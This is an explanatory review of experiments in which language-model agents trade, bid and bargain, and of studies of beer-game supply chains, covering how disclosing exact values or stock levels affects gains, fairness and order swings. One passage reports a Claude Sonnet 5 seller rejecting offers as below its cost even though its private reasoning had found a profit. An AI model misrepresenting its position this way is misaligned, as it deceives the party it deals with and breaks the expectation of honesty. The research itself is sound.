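Copies of one model played all the roles, each prompted to maximize its own gain. Only the information in the prompt changed between levels. The simulations included 90 trade markets and 30 auction markets. Bargaining used 15 pairs of costs and values, each played once with the seller starting and once with the buyer starting.

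One of the trade markets shows how the scoring works. Ana has two units of X and one of Y, and Ben has one of X and two of Y. Ana values X at 45 and Y at 55, while Ben values X at 95 and Y at 5. Each X that Ana trades to Ben therefore adds 50 to their combined gain, as does each Y that Ben trades to Ana.

| Trade | Ana's gain | Ben's gain | Total | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One X for one Y | 10 | 90 | 100 | 50% |
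| Two X for two Y | 20 | 180 | 200 | 100% |
| One X for two Y | 65 | 85 | 150 | 75% |

Two Claude Sonnet 5 agents agreed on the first of these trades when they knew only their own values, on the second when they also knew each other's rankings, and on the third when they knew each other's exact values. Knowing Ben's exact values, Ana can see that one X is worth far more to him than two Y.

Erdogan and colleagues scored every negotiation on two measures. Realized performance is the share of the maximum that the agents obtained. Candidate quality is the score of the best offer made that would have left neither agent worse off. If Ben had offered two Y for two X, and Ana had replied with the third trade and he had accepted, candidate quality would be 100 per cent and realized performance 75 per cent. The 25-point gap would mean that the agents had found the best trade but agreed to a worse one.

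The trade score depends only on the total gain, so it is lower for the third trade than for the second, even though Ana gets a better deal and the gains are divided much more evenly. For bargaining, Erdogan and colleagues instead multiply the two agents' gains, which rewards an even split. By that measure the third trade would score higher than the second, since 65 × 85 = 5,525 and 20 × 180 = 3,600. A fall in the trade score therefore means that the agents created less value in total, not necessarily that they divided it less fairly.

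### Exact values in trade and bargaining

Going from rankings to exact values helped some models in trade and hurt others.

| Model | Gains realized with rankings | With exact values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |

The two models that lost had already used the rankings to find nearly all the available gains, so knowing the exact values could do little except give them a reason to ask for more. The two that gained had more room to improve, and Claude Sonnet 5 made better offers when it knew the exact values.

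Erdogan and colleagues looked for this harder bargaining in the counteroffers, calling one extractive if it raises the proposer's own gain but lowers both the other agent's gain and the total. In markets where the second agent to speak had more scope for such offers, GPT-6 Sol's agents made 0.63 of them per negotiation with rankings and 1.50 with exact values. The second agent's gain rose by 11.1 per cent of the maximum total, while the first agent's fell by 22.5 per cent. GPT-6 Luna's agents also made more extractive offers with exact values, in every group of markets, but their combined gains were still higher than with rankings.

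In bargaining, the total gain is fixed once the two agents agree, so the results depend on whether they agree and how they divide it. The score is 1 for an even split and 0 for no deal. With up to six messages, giving the agents the exact figures, instead of telling them only that a deal was possible, raised GPT-6 Sol's average from 0.71 to 0.83. It lowered GPT-5.1's average by 0.20, to 0.57, and Grok 4.7's by 0.54, to 0.17. With the exact figures, Grok 4.7's agents reached a deal in every negotiation, up from 80 per cent, but they divided the gain very unevenly. Sellers took 98.7 per cent when they spoke first and 17.4 per cent when they spoke second.

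Game theory predicts much of this. With only two messages, the first agent makes an offer and the second can only accept or reject it. If the first agent knows the other's limit, it can ask for nearly everything, and the other still does better by accepting. GPT-5.1's sellers took 97.3 per cent of the gain when they made the offer with this knowledge, and 0.4 per cent when the buyer made the offer. A first agent that doesn't know the exact limit has to ask for less to avoid rejection, and GPT-5.1's sellers took 68.8 per cent in that case. Since the prompts told agents to care only about their own payoff, a lopsided split shows that a model followed its instructions. A designer who wants even splits has to change the instructions, the rules or the information.

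The benefit of disclosure also depended on the gap between the buyer's value and the seller's cost. When the gap was small, few prices suited both, and exact values helped the agents find one. In these cases, every pair of two different models scored higher with exact values, by 8 to 78 points out of 100. When the gap was large, every pair that included GPT-5.1 scored lower with exact values.

### When everyone knows the values and nobody trades

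Disclosing exact values did the most harm in the auction. The software matches bids with asking prices as in Agrawal and colleagues' auction. Each pair trades at the midpoint between the two, and trading stops at the first pair whose bid is below the asking price.

| Model | Gains realized with rankings | With exact values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
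| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

Suppose Ana values a crate of fish at 90 and it costs Ben 50 to supply it. If neither knows the other's figure, Ana has to bid fairly close to 90 to be safe, and Ben has to ask for a price fairly close to 50. A bid of 80 and an asking price of 60 would give a trade at the midpoint, 70. If each knows the other's figure, Ana may bid 55, knowing Ben would still profit, and Ben may ask for 85, knowing Ana would still gain. If they do, there is no trade, and they miss out on a combined gain of 40.

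With exact values, sellers run by all ten models set their asking prices further above their costs, and buyers run by nine of the models bid further below their values. The exception was Gemini 3.7 Flash, the only model whose total gains did not fall. The bids and asking prices still matched the right buyers with the right sellers, and those pairs could have produced more than 99 per cent of the possible gains, but their prices did not meet.

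This is a coordination problem like the one on the quay. Any price between 50 and 90 would suit both Ana and Ben, and each does best by naming the same price as the other, but they can't tell from the values which price the other will name. The auction lasts a single round, so they can't correct a mistake. In Agrawal and colleagues' auction, sellers who could message each other probably also lost sales by holding out, but here the agents held out without any messages. An experiment could test whether the trades return when the designer announces a suggested price along with the values.

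Exact values did more harm when margins were wide. When even the least profitable worthwhile trade offered a gain of 35 to 50, exact values reduced the number of completed trades for nine models and left it unchanged for Claude Sonnet 5. When that gain was between 2 and 8, there was little to bargain over, and several models completed more trades with exact values. Mixing models did not help, as all six pairings of four models earned 4.9 to 14.6 points less with exact values than with rankings.

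The confidence intervals in these experiments cover differences between markets but not between repeated runs of the same market, so a change of a few points for one model is less certain than it looks. This matters much less for a drop of 30 points. Erdogan and colleagues also set all the models to low reasoning effort, and an agent that thought longer about what the other would bid might behave differently.

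### Telling one side only

A designer can also give the exact values to only one side. Erdogan and colleagues tried this in 15 auction markets with four models. Both sides knew the rankings and which side had seen the exact values. With all four models, the sellers' share of the gains fell when only the buyers had seen the values and rose when only the sellers had.

In bargaining, knowing more did not always help an agent. When each side sent one message and the seller went first, sellers run by all ten models earned more if they alone knew the exact figures than if both sides knew only that a deal was possible. When the buyer went first, the same knowledge left sellers run by nine of the models no better off, and sometimes worse off. A seller who can only accept or reject an offer needs to compare it with her own cost, so knowing the buyer's value does not help her. These results do not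 isolate the effect of the seller's extra knowledge, because the uninformed agent also lost the assurance that a deal was possible.

The uninformed side knew that the other side had been told in the auction test, but not in the bargaining test, where the prompt didn't mention it. This difference can affect the result, because an agent that knew its opponent could see its limit might discount the opponent's claims or refuse to give way.

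Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, increased one side's knowledge in steps. A supplier knew its own cost, and a purchaser knew the most it could pay. They named prices for up to ten rounds, with the supplier going first, and made a deal if their prices matched. In one version the cost was 40 and the purchaser's limit 120, and in another they were 70 and 150, so there was always a gain of 80 to divide. The supplier had one of four levels of extra information:

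- nothing about the purchaser;
- a vague hint that the purchaser was in a hurry;
- confirmation that the purchaser was in a hurry and had no other supplier;
- all of this and the purchaser's exact limit.

The supplier took its largest shares of the gain when it knew the limit, with 56 per cent in the first version (a price of about 85) and 68 per cent in the second (about 124). Huang and colleagues describe this as exploitation, but 56 per cent is close to an even split and far below what Grok 4.7's and GPT-5.1's sellers took when they knew the buyer's value and spoke first. Ten rounds of talk give the purchaser more chances to refuse.

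The smaller steps had no consistent effect. The vague hint slightly lowered the supplier's share in the first version and raised it in the second. With the third level of information, the second version produced almost no deals. A supplier that knows the purchaser has nowhere else to go, but doesn't know its limit, may hold out for a price the purchaser can't pay. If so, the extra information hurt the agent that received it. The evidence is weak, however, because Huang and colleagues ran each version only three times and could not match their record of which runs ended in a deal to the levels of information.

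How two sides divide the gain from a trade may depend on the prompt as much as on what each side knows. In the supply-chain negotiations that Liang and Xu (2026) simulated in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the patience that the prompt gave an agent accounted for 90 per cent of the explained variation in this division.

### More goods, longer talk and a mediator

With two goods, an agent needs little more than the other side's ranking of them to find the best trade. Ana only has to know that Ben prefers X to see that she should give him X for Y. Erdogan and colleagues extended the trade markets to six goods and then to ten. At six, the agents could still reach the maximum total if each handed over everything they had more of. At ten, this brought only 43 to 72 per cent of the maximum because some of those transfers lowered the total. To pick out the transfers worth making, an agent had to know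 how much each side valued each good, not just how they ranked them.

Exact values were then better than rankings. With ten goods, they raised candidate quality for all ten models and realized performance for nine, while GPT-6 Sol's performance barely changed. GPT-5.1, which had lost almost nine points when given exact values with two goods, rose from 63.8 to 80.4 per cent of the maximum. The number of goods at which exact values become better is uncertain, because adding goods changed the possible trades in several ways at once and all the markets came from six original ones.

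Talk can partly replace disclosure. When Erdogan and colleagues lengthened the trade negotiations from two messages to twelve, GPT-5.1's realized gains rose by 30.6 points if the agents started with only their own values, and by 2.8 points if they started with each other's exact values. The pattern was similar for eight of the ten models. An agent that doesn't know what the other wants can ask, or learn from which offers the other rejects.

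In bargaining, allowing more messages made splits more even. Among agents that knew the exact values and reached a deal, Claude Opus 5.5's score rose from 0.24 with two messages to 0.92 with six, and GPT-6 Luna's rose from 0.02 to 0.83. With six messages, the second agent could make counteroffers instead of only accepting or rejecting. However, GPT-5.1 agents often asked for more near the end. When they knew the exact values, 17 of 30 negotiations reached the fifth of six messages, the last chance to make an offer, and in 13 of those the agent raised its demand.

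Agents can also learn false information by talking. In one negotiation, the seller, Claude Sonnet 5, had a cost of 22.4, and the buyer, GPT-5.1, had a value of 26.6. Each knew only its own figure. The buyer offered 23.3, then 25, then 26. The seller rejected every offer, saying each was below its cost, although after the second offer it had correctly calculated a profit of 2.6 in its private reasoning. The buyer concluded that the cost was probably above 25. They made no deal, and both got nothing. If the software had disclosed the cost, the buyer would have known the claim was false.

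Exact values helped most when given to an agent with no stake in the trade. In one test, a third copy of the model received the information and proposed a trade to maximize the total, which the other two accepted or rejected in private. In the markets where the second agent had more scope for extractive offers, this mediator came close to the maximum with exact values, while agents who negotiated directly did better with rankings than with exact values. With less information, however, direct negotiation beat mediation, because the mediator could not ask questions. The test covered four models. It changed the goal and the rules as well as the recipient of the information, so it doesn't show that the recipient alone made the difference. But it suggests that a designer who has exact values could do better by giving them to a neutral party than by withholding them from everyone.

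### Stock levels along a supply chain

In trade, an agent that knows the other side's exact valuations can use them to demand a better price. Firms that buy at fixed prices can't use each other's stock levels this way, so sharing them should be less risky. The beer game, which dates from the 1960s at MIT (*LLMs for Supply Chain Management*, 2025), tests how much sharing helps.

Beer passes from a manufacturer to a distributor, a wholesaler, a retailer and then customers, while orders travel the other way. In each period, a firm receives an order from the firm below it, ships what it can and places its own order with the firm above. Orders and deliveries take time to arrive. Each firm pays for every unit it has in stock and twice as much for every unit it owes. Each firm sees its own stock and incoming orders, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

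Small changes in demand can turn into large changes in orders further up the chain. Suppose that customers normally buy 4 units and that each firm wants to keep one period's demand in stock, which it judges by its latest order. It then orders what the firm below has ordered, plus any increase since last time or minus any decrease. If customers start buying 5 units, and the delays are left out for simplicity, the orders are as follows:

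| Who orders | Before | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Retailer | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Wholesaler | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Distributor | 4 | 12 | 0 |
| Manufacturer (production) | 4 | 20 | 0 |

Each firm treats orders from the firm below it as if they were real demand. Swings in orders grow as they move up the chain, which is called the bullwhip effect. Delays make it worse, because people tend to forget what they have already ordered. A retailer who needs ten crates and orders ten every day until the first delivery arrives on the fourth day ends up with thirty or forty.

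In a 2006 experiment, Rachel Croson and Karen Donohue told every player how customer demand was distributed, kept prices constant and removed the other usual business causes of the bullwhip effect. The effect remained, and *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026) reports that Croson and Donohue traced it partly to players' failure to count goods they had ordered but not yet received. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) reports that letting players see each other's stock reduced the swings in orders but did not eliminate them.

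Jiang, Hong and colleagues ran the game with language models in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026). Customers bought between 0 and 8 units in each of 20 periods, with every number equally likely. Each agent's goal was to minimize its own costs. In 32 runs the agents saw only their own position, and in another 32 they saw the stock and unfilled orders of all four firms. The table gives the median variance of orders, which measures how much they swung, next to figures for people from a 2023 replication of Croson and Donohue's experiment at two universities.

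| Players | No sharing | Full sharing | Reduction | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.73 | 11.12 | 41% | below 0.001 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.29 | 9.50 | 23% | 0.042 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.07 | 20.70 | 10% | 0.044 |
| GPT-5 | 13.88 | 11.88 | 14% | 0.018 |
| People, University of Texas at Dallas | 20.46 | 17.58 | 14% | 0.221 |
| People, University of Wisconsin–Madison | 30.91 | 19.83 | 36% | 0.048 |

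The models showed the bullwhip effect as people do, and sharing information reduced it for all of them. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models use shared information more consistently than people. The p-values support this, but the sizes of the reductions do not, because the reductions in both human groups fall within the models' range. GPT-5 and the people in Dallas both improved by 14 per cent, but only GPT-5's improvement was statistically significant. People's orders were also much more erratic, and a few players placed enormous ones. Without sharing, the average variance in Dallas was 8,434 and the median was about 20, so averages are useless for comparing people with models here. At Madison, the average rose with sharing even though the median fell by a third.

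Full sharing also lowered the chain's total costs, by 9 per cent for GPT-4.1 and 27 per cent for GPT-5. Part of the gain may have come from the prompt, which told only the agents with full information to use it "to make globally optimal decisions". That instruction may have led agents to consider the whole chain's costs instead of just their own. Giving both groups the same instruction would separate its effect from that of sharing. An earlier replication with GPT-4, by another researcher, found no significant effect of sharing (p = 0.573).

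Even with full sharing, the agents still gave too little weight to goods on the way, so sharing reduced the swings but did not remove this cause of them. Making one agent more capable did not reliably help either. When Jiang and colleagues replaced a single wholesaler, distributor or manufacturer with a stronger reasoning model, without letting the firms see each other's information, that firm became better at reacting to misleading orders and its costs fell, but the chain's total costs rose.

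Few real firms would show their stock to the whole chain. In *LLM-based Agents in Supply Chain Games*, a short paper at the AAMAS conference on multi-agent systems, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) therefore added three treatments in which only two neighbours shared information: retailer and wholesaler, wholesaler and distributor, or distributor and manufacturer. They used DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen 2.5 32B and Llama 3.1 8B, with 32 runs of 20 periods for each version.

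Every form of sharing significantly reduced the variance of orders compared with no sharing, and Jiang and colleagues report that sharing between two neighbours brought benefits comparable to full sharing. This is plausible, because a firm that can see its customer's stock can tell whether a large order reflects real demand or restocking. But the paper doesn't give average variances for the five treatments, and finding that each kind of sharing is better than none doesn't show that they are equally good or which pair of neighbours should share.

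The choice of model mattered at least as clearly. DeepSeek's orders swung less than Qwen's and Llama's in all five treatments, and Qwen's less than Llama's. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the two Llama agents that shared information with stronger models, the chain became about as steady as one run entirely by Qwen. In the other study, a single stronger agent without shared information had made the chain worse, so the benefit may come from having two stronger agents that can see each other's stock. Running the chain with the same two agents but no sharing between them would test this.
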